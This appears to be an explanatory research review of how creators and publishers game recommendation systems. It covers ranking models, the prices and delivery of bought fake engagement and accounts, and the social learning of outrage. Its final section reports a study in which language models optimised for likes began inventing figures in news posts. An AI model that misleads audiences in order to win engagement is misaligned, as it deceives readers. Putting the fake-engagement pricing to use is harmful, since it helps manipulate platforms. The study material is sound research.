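The best evidence that gaming depletes a shared resource comes from company experiments reported in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Facebook removed some of the quality signals from the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. Removing the signals aimed at clickbait and at pages that exist mainly to show ads had the biggest effect. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube ran the opposite test, demoting videos that it classed as trashy or like tabloid journalism. Watch time was down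 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

A company that judged either change by its first few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The experiments show that people gradually tire of a worse feed. Because they compare individuals who saw different feeds on the same platform, they cannot show how much of the loss is shared, or whether one person's bad experience makes others less trusting.

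### Paying creators for what users gain

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about competition. In their model, the platform shows each user the *K* most relevant items, and the user picks one, partly for reasons the platform can't predict, such as mood. Creators choose what kind of content to make and earn in proportion to how much users benefit from it.

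Yao and colleagues calculated the price of anarchy, which is the greatest total benefit that users could possibly get divided by the least that competition can leave them with. It is always below 2, so competition never costs users more than half of the possible benefit. For long lists and unpredictable users, it is below roughly:

**1 + 1 / ((1 + β) × log K)**

Here β measures how unpredictable users' choices are, on a scale where relevance runs from 0 to 1. A longer list helps because it gives users more chances to find something that suits them in a way the platform missed. With 35 items and β = 1, the full formula limits the loss to about 15%. But the logarithm grows slowly, and if users nearly always choose the most relevant item (β = 0.1), they could still lose up to 39%. The guarantee is almost as strong when creators must learn what works by trial and error.

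Competition among creators can serve users badly if creators earn the same for every view, however satisfied the viewer is. Yao and colleagues imagine a large group of users who will watch anything but never enjoy it much, and another group who want specialist content that only a few creators can make. Creators paid by views all make bland content for the first group, including those who could have served the second. If each user sees only one recommendation, almost all the satisfaction users could have had can be lost.

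These findings are compatible with those of Immorlica and colleagues, because in that model creators earn 1 for being shown, whatever the user gets. Yao and colleagues leave out gaming by assuming that the platform knows each item's true relevance. They call their payment rule a reward for engagement, but it would work as they describe only if engagement accurately measured user benefit. Their result is therefore better evidence for paying creators according to what users gain than for the rankings platforms actually use.

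### Choosing weights that are hard to game

A platform that cannot observe how much users benefit must decide how much weight to give each signal. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, studied this choice in a model where two creators compete for one user. Signals differ in how well they reflect what the user values, how accurately the platform can predict them, and how hard they are for a creator to inflate.

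The two creators face the same costs, so in equilibrium each puts the same effort into inflating each signal. Their efforts cancel out, and the better item comes first as often as it would if nobody gamed the ranking. The user loses nothing, but both creators waste effort, because either one would come first less often if they stopped alone. If one signal costs twice as much to inflate as another with the same weight, creators put half as much effort into inflating it and waste half as much on it.

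The best weights for users therefore differ from the best weights for creators. For users, each weight should be proportional to how well the signal reflects value, divided by the variance of the prediction. A signal that reflects value twice as well but has four times the variance should get half the weight. How easily creators can game a signal doesn't affect the best weights for users, but creators are better off when the platform favours signals that are hard to inflate.

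The conclusion about users assumes that both creators can game the ranking equally easily and that gaming does not harm the person who sees the post. These assumptions seldom hold for fake engagement or clickbait. If one creator can buy likes for less than the other, their efforts no longer cancel out, and the worse item may win. In the Immorlica model, by contrast, gaming directly reduces the user's benefit. Resistance to gaming should therefore matter to users as well on a platform with bot operators and misleading headlines.

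Milli and colleagues also tested their formula for users on data covering about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They ranked popular links from 2017 by six reactions, assuming that a "love" reaction meant the user valued the link. Facebook gave each emoji reaction, including "angry", five times the weight of a like. The formula's weights produced more user value, by this definition, than Facebook's, and the links they ranked highest contained less misinformation and came from better sources. The test reused old reactions, so creators had no chance to adapt to the new weights.

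There is some evidence that they would have adapted. Milli and colleagues quote a leaked document in which Facebook's researchers reported that European political parties felt a change to the ranking had forced them to be more negative.

### How quickly the platform learns

Creators also have to consider how soon good work will be rewarded. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, modelled a platform that chooses between creators based on their earlier posts. In their model, effort on today's post can bring recommendations only later, and creators value later rewards less than immediate ones.

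The platform's learning rate affects how much a new post changes future recommendations. Standard learning algorithms use a low rate when they run for a long time, so that one unusual result has little effect. Suppose a creator values each period 10% less than the one before, and the cost of a post is the square of the effort put into it. Effort can then be at most nine times the learning rate, so it approaches zero as the rate does. The maximum is 0.09 for a rate of 0.01 and 0.009 for a rate of 0.001.

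Hu and colleagues' remedy is to stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a set standard. With ten creators and the same costs, the platform can sustain an effort of just under 0.3. If it demands more, creators would rather be dropped than make the effort. The sustainable standard also falls as the number of creators grows, because each expects a smaller share of the audience. A more elaborate version avoids this by giving creators different standards, so they specialise in different groups of users.

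The proofs for the simpler version assume that the platform sees the true quality of every post after each round and that a dropped creator cannot return under a new account.

A platform that learns quickly from feedback rewards good new work sooner, but a burst of fake likes also takes effect sooner. Hu and colleagues mention earlier work in which a platform delayed its use of feedback to discourage gaming, and explain that in their model, such a delay would fail to encourage effort.

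### Competing to appear in AI answers

When an AI assistant answers a question from several web pages, publishers compete for citations instead of places in a feed. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models this competition by treating each document as a point in space, with similar documents close together. The assistant's answer blends its own knowledge with the documents closest to the question. In the model, publishers gain by moving their documents nearer to the answer but are penalized for straying from what they originally wanted to say.

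The assistant's answer, unlike the question, changes when publishers change their documents. If the answer is the average of five documents, shifting one document by one unit shifts the answer by a fifth of a unit in the same direction. In simulations with five publishers, answers became less relevant to the question as the assistant relied more on the publishers' documents and less on its own knowledge.

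Whether publishers ever stop rewriting their documents also depends on how credit is assigned. If the document closest to the answer gets all the credit, they almost never stop. Dekel and colleagues proved that they do stop if credit falls linearly with a document's distance from the answer and the assistant uses every document. The proof does not extend to assistants that first select a few documents, as most search-based ones do. Readers don't always benefit when publishers stop, since the winner-takes-all rule usually produced more relevant answers, except when the assistant added no knowledge of its own.

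AI tools can also weaken the incentive to produce good material. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers creators who use AI systems that draw on other creators' work. One creator's effort improves everyone's content, so each is tempted to do less and rely on the rest. Creators contribute too little because others get much of the benefit, which is the reverse of Hardin's problem.

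Ohayon and colleagues showed that there may be no stable outcome if the best item gets all the attention, or if the platform divides attention in proportion to quality. They propose reserving a maximum share of attention for each creator and granting more of that share as the creator's quality rises, so that creators don't lose attention by helping a rival.

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which a user's own AI agent collects recommendations from several platforms and picks one. Platforms can exaggerate how well an item fits the request, for example by advertising an item with a true value of 0.4 at 0.7 or even 1. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a value of 1 for every item. The agent then has to choose at random, like the household in Anderson and de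 Palma's model that cannot tell which letters are worth opening. If four items have true values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the user gets 0.5 on average.

The agent can correct for exaggeration by comparing each item the user consumes with what the platform claimed, and discounting that platform's later claims accordingly. A platform that always exaggerates by the same amount then does little lasting harm, because the agent learns to subtract that amount. Learning takes time because each purchase tests only one platform. Suppose there are 20 platforms, exaggeration is constant, and accurate comparison would give the user 0.2 more per choice than staying with one platform. If the agent fully updates its record after each purchase, 100 purchases are enough to guarantee that the user is no worse off on average for having switched. In experiments based on Amazon data, these records helped correct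 the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

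## The market for fake engagement

Models of competition for recommendations have to assume a cost of gaming. The cost of fake engagement is easy to find because sellers advertise their prices. Some businesses supply phone numbers for opening accounts, some sell accounts, and some use accounts to produce likes, views and comments. Websites called panels sell this engagement to the public, usually for cryptocurrency.

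### Phone numbers and accounts

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone before they open an account, which is meant to confirm that a person is signing up. SIM farms get around this check by using thousands of SIM cards to receive codes for paying customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines a year of prices for this service, using the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price and stock of verifications for more than 500 platforms in every country.

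The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that verifying a fake account in the year to July 2025 cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules, and argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025.

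However, a buyer can get around one country's rules by using phone numbers from another. Few people would notice that a Facebook account commenting on American politics was registered with a Russian number. On Telegram and WhatsApp the phone number is visible, so a foreign one is more likely to give the account away. Dek and colleagues found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices in the countries about to vote rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. The visibility of phone numbers may explain the difference. The increases suggest demand from influence operations, but prices do not show who was buying.

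When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large seller and more than 90% of the time with numbers from another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number, since platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers but struggle to tell physical SIM cards from those of ordinary customers. Five attempts at the average American price would cost $1.30. "The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Star (*Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, 2025). The platform may still block the account later.

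Many buyers skip this step and buy ready-made accounts. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, has tested platforms' defences six times since 2019 by buying fake engagement. In the latest round, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) found in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* that average account prices ranged from less than one euro cent for Instagram to about 72 cents for VKontakte, a Russian social network. They interpret higher prices partly as a sign that a platform is working harder to stop fake accounts.

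Accounts that already have an audience cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, but the total was more than $64 million, or nearly $1,700 per account, so a minority of very expensive accounts made up much of it. Many of the accounts may never have sold. A buyer gets followers and a history that would otherwise take time to build, and both make the account look more trustworthy to users and to the platform.

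### Panels

A panel works much like an online shop, with a list of services and a price for each. Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of fake social media engagement services*, collected the lists of 58 English-language panels every day from March to August 2020. They found 294 kinds of service for 59 platforms, including followers, reviews, website visits and plays on music services. They counted about 61,000 separate offers when they included variations.

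| Service | Median price per 1,000 | Middle half of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram views | $0.08 | $0.03–0.25 |
| Instagram likes | $1.43 | $0.80–2.88 |
| Instagram followers | $4.62 | $2.20–8.50 |
| Instagram comments | $25.00 | $8.76–60.00 |
| YouTube views | $2.10 | $1.35–3.00 |
| YouTube likes | $9.00 | $5.00–13.56 |
| YouTube subscribers | $16.52 | $10.80–22.80 |
| YouTube comments | $42.00 | $29.50–62.26 |

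Views are cheap because they are easy to automate. Comments cost more, probably because people had to write the better ones. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues wondered whether AI-generated text would reduce the need for human writers. Their price data predate chatbots that could write a passable comment on almost anything, so the price gap between likes and comments may have narrowed.

Most panels appear to resell engagement supplied by others. Earlier research identified botnets (networks of hijacked devices) as the main source of fake engagement, but the panels' customers do not deal with botnet operators. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues often found the same description, with the same spelling mistakes, on several panels. Six panels offered identically worded Google reviews at different prices. Some panels sold ready-made panels, with hosting and a website, to people who wanted to become resellers,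 so someone can enter the trade without controlling any fake accounts.

Customers can pay extra for gradual delivery or for accounts from a particular country or of one gender. Many sellers also offer "refills", a promise to replace engagement that the platform removes, usually for a few weeks or months. If the seller keeps this promise, the platform's removals cost the seller money and the buyer's count stays inflated.

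A "power like", meaning a like from a celebrity or another account with a large following, cost $0.25, about 175 times the median price of an ordinary Instagram like. Sellers claimed that power likes influenced Instagram's recommendations more than ordinary likes did. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues did not buy any services, so they could not check this claim or find out whether accounts advertised as "real" differed from the rest.

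Sellers of fake popularity have to earn their customers' trust. On underground forums, the most active sellers tended to start by giving away small amounts of engagement or selling it cheaply, and some panels also offered free samples. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on the messaging app Telegram, examined 68 channels that advertised fake engagement and often sent customers to panels. Of these, 39 posted pictures as proof that earlier orders had worked.

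### Payment

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to follow ten cryptocurrency payments that the NATO centre had made to ten sellers, but could reliably trace only four. The other six went through payment companies that pool customers' money, so the public transaction record no longer shows whose money is whose.

The addresses behind the four traceable payments had together received about $433,000 since 2023. One seller, apparently based in Russia, received $265,000 of this and was much more active in 2024, a year of many elections, than afterwards. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues consider these sums incomplete, because a seller can create new addresses at almost no cost. Even so, the sums are modest for businesses with customers around the world. The harm from fake engagement could be much larger than these sums, since the price of a like does not include the damage to the ranking.

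### What the NATO centre bought

Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues set up 28 accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They then bought engagement for the posts and received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. They identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered this engagement.

They give the cost as €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. However, their summary gives the same €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, for which the listed costs add up to €251. The ten cryptocurrency payments came to about $230, so the posts probably cost a similar amount.

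The centre checked the engagement over the next four weeks and the accounts after five.

| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2024 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99.32% | 70.35% |
| X | 82% | 61.91% | 43.41% |
| YouTube | 55% | 78.71% | 56.20% |
| Bluesky | 55% | not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93.48% | 79.40% |
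| Instagram | 22% | 98.62% | 84.03% |
| TikTok | 4% | 99.85% | 68.13% or 83.13% |

For TikTok in 2025, the centre's table has 68.13% and its text has 83.13%. Either figure is an improvement on 2024.

On average, platforms had removed 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. This is a simple average of seven results, which ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte. The average is still almost 50% without Bluesky, a newer social network, so its addition does not explain the increase.

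Deleting the accounts did not reliably remove the engagement they had produced. On the average platform, between 72% and 74% of the engagement was still up, depending on which TikTok figure is right. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement disappeared. TikTok removed some of the engagement but almost none of the accounts, which could then serve other customers.

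These survival rates do not measure how much the buyer benefited. A like that a platform deletes in the third week may already have helped the post while it was new. Slower delivery could therefore matter more than later removal, at least on feeds that favour recent posts. Sellers delivered about 76.5% of their orders within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. If any sellers refilled their orders, the table would also understate how much engagement the platforms removed.

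Reporting the accounts made little difference. Five days after the centre reported a sample of those still active, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. X had removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. TikTok removed the fake engagement from the posts that the centre sent to it directly but left similar engagement on other posts.

In the test with advertisements, the centre ran ads on five platforms from accounts it had bought. The platforms' own advertising systems delivered 206,234 views for €130. The centre then spent €121 on fake comments for the ads and received 17,442. Sellers delivered more than three times as many comments as ordered on Instagram, but only about a quarter of the order on X, a fifth on YouTube, less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. TikTok had left most of the fake engagement on ordinary posts in place, so a platform can evidently be good at stopping one kind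 of fake engagement and poor at stopping another.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also looked at what else the fake accounts were promoting. Most of it was commercial, including cryptocurrency scams, but they found some political material on every platform except Instagram. On Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok, the accounts followed or shared content that praised China's armed forces. This does not prove that anyone paid for the promotion, because fake accounts may follow popular pages to look like ordinary users.

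### Reposting the same post again and again

An account on X can also multiply its own signals by undoing a repost and then reposting the same item, which may put the item in front of its followers again. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano et al., 2026) compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a computer with requests. In this analogy, the limited resource is the public's attention.

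The study covered 4.43 billion reposts made between April 2025 and March 2026, all from chains of at least 1,000 reactions to posts that X had classified as Japanese. Repeats were rare, occurring in only 0.20% of pairs of a user and a post they had reposted. Even so, 895,086 posts were reposted three or more times by the same account. Of the accounts that did this, 2.4% did it to at least 100 posts, and they were responsible for 88% of the cases.

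Toya and colleagues classed a post's repeats as organised if at least three of these habitual accounts had repeated it and they made up at least half of the accounts that did. Only 9.5% of the repeated posts met this test, but they received 83% of the repeats. Of those repeats, 98% promoted posts written only in Chinese characters, and most of these posts appeared to be commercial spam, such as adult content and offers of quick money. Less than 0.5% matched a list of political words. When political posts were repeated, it was usually by a single account, which could as easily belong to an enthusiast as to a paid operator.

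To see whether repeats were followed by growth, the researchers matched posts that had early repeats with posts that had grown in the same way without them, then compared how many different people reacted within a week. The result depended most on the usual reach of the repeating account, estimated from how many people had reacted after its earlier reposts. When that reach was low, posts with repeats in the first six hours had a little over 40% of the audience of their matches. Posts repeated in the first hour by accounts with high reach had an audience about 30% larger than their matches, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers looked at repeats over the first three or six hours.

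More repeats were not associated with more growth. Toya and colleagues also matched repeated posts with posts that an account of similar reach had reposted only once, and found almost no overall difference in final audience. This suggests that a repeat mainly shows a post to the same followers again.

The comparison cannot establish cause and effect. Accounts with little reach may push posts that are already failing, and the researchers found suitable matches for only 0.5% to 7% of the repeated posts. They also left most of the Chinese-language spam out of the growth analysis. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the largest organised operations achieved their aims.

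Toya and colleagues did not find that repeat reposting took reach from other posts, but they could not measure this directly because they had no data on which posts users saw. X's filter for already-seen posts may also keep many repeats out of the "For You" feed. But repeats inflate the reaction count, so anyone who judges a post by that count will overestimate how many people it reached.

### How far a bought signal moves a ranking

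Good evidence shows that fake engagement is cheap and often isn't removed, but there is much less evidence on how much it changes a post's ranking. The NATO centre bought engagement for its posts but did not report a comparison group of posts that received none, so its results cannot show how many extra people the purchases reached.

Continued sales of fake engagement don't prove that it affects rankings, because many buyers may only want a bigger number to show people. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can give a project a star. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes start-ups that buy stars because investors look at them, and programmers who buy them to impress employers. These purchases can serve their purpose without affecting a recommendation system.

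Hao He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars attract real ones. To identify fake stars, they searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except star one project, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. Among projects with suspected campaigns, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more the next month, about five times as much. After two months, fake stars were associated with slightly fewer new real ones.

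Fake stars may have attracted a few real users who then found little reason to stay. It may also be that people who buy stars tend to run weaker projects, which would have lost momentum anyway. The study measured attention from other users, not ranking position.

In the clearest experiment, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) tested the effect of single votes on Reddit, which ranks posts by users' votes. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Four days later, they recorded the post's score and subtracted their own vote.

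One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and made the post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. One downvote lowered the final score by 5%. A few very popular posts strongly influence such averages, but the upvote's effect was still statistically significant without the top 1% of posts. In a parallel experiment on comments, an upvote did not significantly raise the average final score, while a downvote lowered it by 37%.

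Because the votes were random, the experiment shows that a tiny false signal can change how well a post does, but not how much of the change came from the ranking and how much from people copying the votes they could see. Reddit also counted votes directly, whereas a fake like on X affects a post's score indirectly, and a platform can learn to ignore accounts whose likes carry no information about other users.

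Better placement does not guarantee a much larger audience either. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, a 2023 study by Schlessinger and colleagues that Toya and colleagues cite, estimated that appearing in Twitter's list of trends modestly increased the number of posts on a topic.

Researchers could test the effect directly by buying engagement for a random half of a set of similar posts and comparing how many strangers each half reached. None of these studies did that on a current engagement-based feed. Even a small effect could make gaming profitable. At the 2020 median price, 1,000 Instagram likes cost $1.43, so a creator who values each extra viewer at one cent would profit if the likes brought in at least 144 extra viewers.

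## How gaming spreads from one account to many

Gaming by one account does little harm on a large platform, so the damage depends on how readily gaming spreads. An account that buys a thousand likes is more likely to earn back the money if they attract real likes, which bring in viewers at no further cost. The purchase may also give rivals a reason to buy likes.

Gaming can spread in four ways. Fake signals can attract genuine ones, people can learn to repeat whatever earned them likes, a platform can change its formula for everybody at once, and software can adjust posts to suit an audience. Researchers have run randomised experiments on fake signals and learning. The evidence on formula changes comes mainly from leaked documents, and the evidence on software comes from simulations.

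### How fake popularity becomes real

Suppose each like on a post leads to *r* more, either because the ranking then shows the post to more people or because the count impresses those who see it. The new likes lead to further likes in turn, so the total is:

**real likes = bought likes × r / (1 − r)**

A hundred bought likes attract 25 real ones if *r* is 0.2, 100 if it is 0.5, and 900 if it is 0.9. If *r* were 1 or more, the post would keep spreading until no one was left to reach.

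In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral published the results of an experiment they ran on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither. According to MIT News, a fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Fake downvotes attracted more downvotes, but other users gave enough extra upvotes to cancel them out. In a post on his own site, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) described the result as path dependence, meaning that later ratings depend on which ratings happened to come first.

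The effect varies between sites and between topics. Glenski and Weninger found the opposite in their experiment on Reddit comments, where only the downvotes had a lasting effect. On the site Muchnik studied, fake upvotes led to more upvotes under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. A single value of *r* therefore can't describe a whole platform.

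Earlier research had shown how much early popularity can matter. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. When participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict, especially if the researchers also sorted the songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly, but quality only partly determined which songs became hits.

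In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts then showed 12,207 participants a falsified chart in which the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and vice versa. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs recovered in the long run. Besides moving downloads from good songs to bad ones, the false chart led participants to download fewer songs in total, so all the songs were competing for fewer downloads. However, reversing an entire chart is a much bigger intervention than buying likes for one post.

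None of these experiments fully separated copying a visible number from clicking on whatever is at the top. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Ranking Effect* with 585 American Reddit users. Each participant looked at ten-post screenshots of Reddit's Popular feed and picked up to three posts to read. The researchers rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different positions, and hid the vote and comment counts from some participants.

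Moving a post from the top of the feed to the lower half cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Whether the counts were shown, and how large they were, made no measurable difference. Only 27 of the 585 participants said that a post's position had influenced them. Position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was.

All the posts were already popular, which may have made the counts uninformative, and choosing something to read isn't the same as voting for it. Still, the result suggests that much of a fake signal's effect on a ranked feed comes from changing the post's position. If so, users who ignore like counts are affected almost as much as those who pay attention to them.

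In *Attention Markets, Reward Curvature, and the Case for De-Weaponizing the Information Sphere* (2026), the economist Thiemo Fetzer argues that a little extra early engagement can lead the ranking to show a post to a much larger group, whose reactions then spread it further. This makes a slight lead very valuable, so creators escalate with provocation and constant posting. Fetzer presents this as a concept and does not test it.

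### Learning what earns likes

Creators can respond to a ranking formula without studying it, because they can see which of their own posts did well. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found that models of reward learning, which scientists first developed to explain how animals repeat rewarded actions, also fitted people's posting well in four large datasets. In an accompanying experiment, changing how frequently people received likes changed how quickly they posted again.

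*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examines what people post as well as how often. The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and the rest about United Airlines staff having a passenger dragged off an overbooked plane. The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish.

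They then tested whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage the next. Their model adjusted for each user's number of tweets, followers, feedback on other tweets, and outrage over the previous week. A user whose outrage received twice the usual feedback expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day.

This effect is small, but it could add up across millions of users, and politicians and other people with large followings can see their feedback rise by far more than 100%. The effect was weaker among users who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. For negative tweets in general, the link was weaker among the politically engaged users and absent among the others.

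Correlations like these can be misleading. A scandal that keeps people angry for two days will produce more likes for outrage on the first day and more outrage on the second, even if nobody learns anything. The result held up when Brady and colleagues controlled for events on particular days. They also ran two experiments, each with 120 people, to test the causal claim.

Participants in these experiments scrolled through a feed of 12 tweets, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Their task was to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average for everyone, but the feeds differed. Half the participants saw a feed with nine outraged tweets, and the other half saw only neutral tweets.

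On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, the odds of picking outrage were almost five to one among those who had seen the outraged feed. The other group leaned towards the neutral tweet. Both groups chose outrage more often as the likes came in, but the group that had seen the neutral feed changed more. People can evidently pick up a successful style by watching others, then confirm from their own results that it works. But the experimenters asked participants to maximise likes, so the results don't show how much people care about likes when nobody asks them to.

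Outrage can be sincere and justified, and Brady and colleagues point out that it helps people organise against injustice, so it is not always gaming. The same kind of learning would spread careful explanations if those earned the most likes. It spreads gaming when posts get more engagement for doing something that does not serve the audience, and some evidence suggests that this happens. In *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?*, Yu, Chen and Wang (2026) looked for language that overstates how important, urgent or shocking something is. On Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, posts with such language got modestly more engagement than other posts by the same accounts.

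A single success can also change what a creator does next. Chan and colleagues cite work by Gurjar and colleagues, who found that users who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their later posts resemble the one that brought them attention.

### Facebook's change of formula in 2018

Creators change one at a time when they learn from likes, but when a platform changes its formula, the rewards for posting change for every creator on the same day, including those who have never looked at a rival's page.

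In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would give priority to "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations among friends and family. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported on internal documents about the change in The Wall Street Journal in September 2021, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. The documents gave these points for each interaction:

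| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment or reshare | 30 |

Ten significant comments were worth as many points as 300 likes, whether the commenters were pleased or angry. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Later in 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that divisive posts were doing unusually well and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. Facebook's researchers also heard from the European political parties whose complaints Milli and colleagues quoted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new formula. The researchers concluded that publishers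 and parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism because these drew the comments and reactions that the formula rewarded.

The documents are good evidence of what the parties told Facebook and what its staff believed, but weaker evidence that the formula caused the change. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that runs a negative campaign has an obvious reason to blame someone else. There was also no comparison group of parties under the old formula. Facebook replied to the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

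A new formula can change both which posts users see and what people write, and these effects are easy to confuse. Even if people had posted the same things, users would have seen more divisive material, because the ranking would have picked more of it. Only the complaints about changed behaviour are relevant to whether gaming spread. Researchers could test them by classifying the parties' posts from before and after January 2018 and comparing them with the same parties' posts on other platforms.

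Yu and colleagues examined 13,060 posts from July 2026 by 330 accounts on six platforms. They found that the language of tweets was no more distorted than that of posts on YouTube or Bluesky. If a formula that rewards replies makes creators more inflammatory, their posts on X should be more extreme than posts elsewhere. X did have by far the most distorted language when the researchers counted each tweet together with its top five replies. The replies had 3.5 times as much distortion as the tweets they answered, or 1.5 times as much when the researchers compared texts of equal length.

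This is limited evidence against the Facebook researchers' conclusion. Yu and colleagues chose the accounts by hand, and their software missed more than half of the emotionally loaded language that human readers noticed. A creator can also provoke a furious argument with a polite question, and the software would find the distortion only in the replies.

### Posts that software adapts to an audience

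A person needs weeks or months to learn what an audience likes, but a company can train a language model on thousands of audience choices in an afternoon. Every account that uses the model then writes in the style that audiences chose.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote social media posts based on news articles, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. Twenty simulated users, played by another AI model, chose between pairs of posts. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning posts. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the users' comments.

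After the second kind of training, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, a gain of 7.5 points over an even split. The share of its posts that El and Zou's checking software flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% (from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49), which is the 188.6% increase given in the paper's summary. Llama gained 2.4 points from the same training, but the flagged share of its posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

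El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. The first audience consisted of characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

| Model and training | Flagged posts, first audience | Flagged posts, second audience |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning posts only | 1.66% → 3.97% | 2.70% → 2.38% |
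| Qwen, winning posts and comments | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Llama, winning posts only | 7.78% → 6.64% | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Llama, winning posts and comments | 7.78% → 5.53% | 5.86% → 5.66% |

All eight trained versions won more often than the untrained models, but only three, all versions of Qwen, produced more flagged posts. Models could therefore become more popular with these audiences without inventing more. Some of the variation is probably chance, because the untrained models' figures also differ between the two audiences, even though those models had learned nothing from either.

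The checking software counted a post as disinformation only if it contained numbers that were not in the article. One such post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article gave it as at least 78. A post without numbers could mislead readers badly and still pass. The simulated users saw only the two posts, so they could not penalize an invented figure. El and Zou acknowledge that real users sometimes know better or look things up.

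The experiment also tested whether the training worked on humans for the sales pitches, but not for the social media posts. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 choices. The experiment shows that optimising for an audience can make a model less accurate, but it does not support a general rule that it will.

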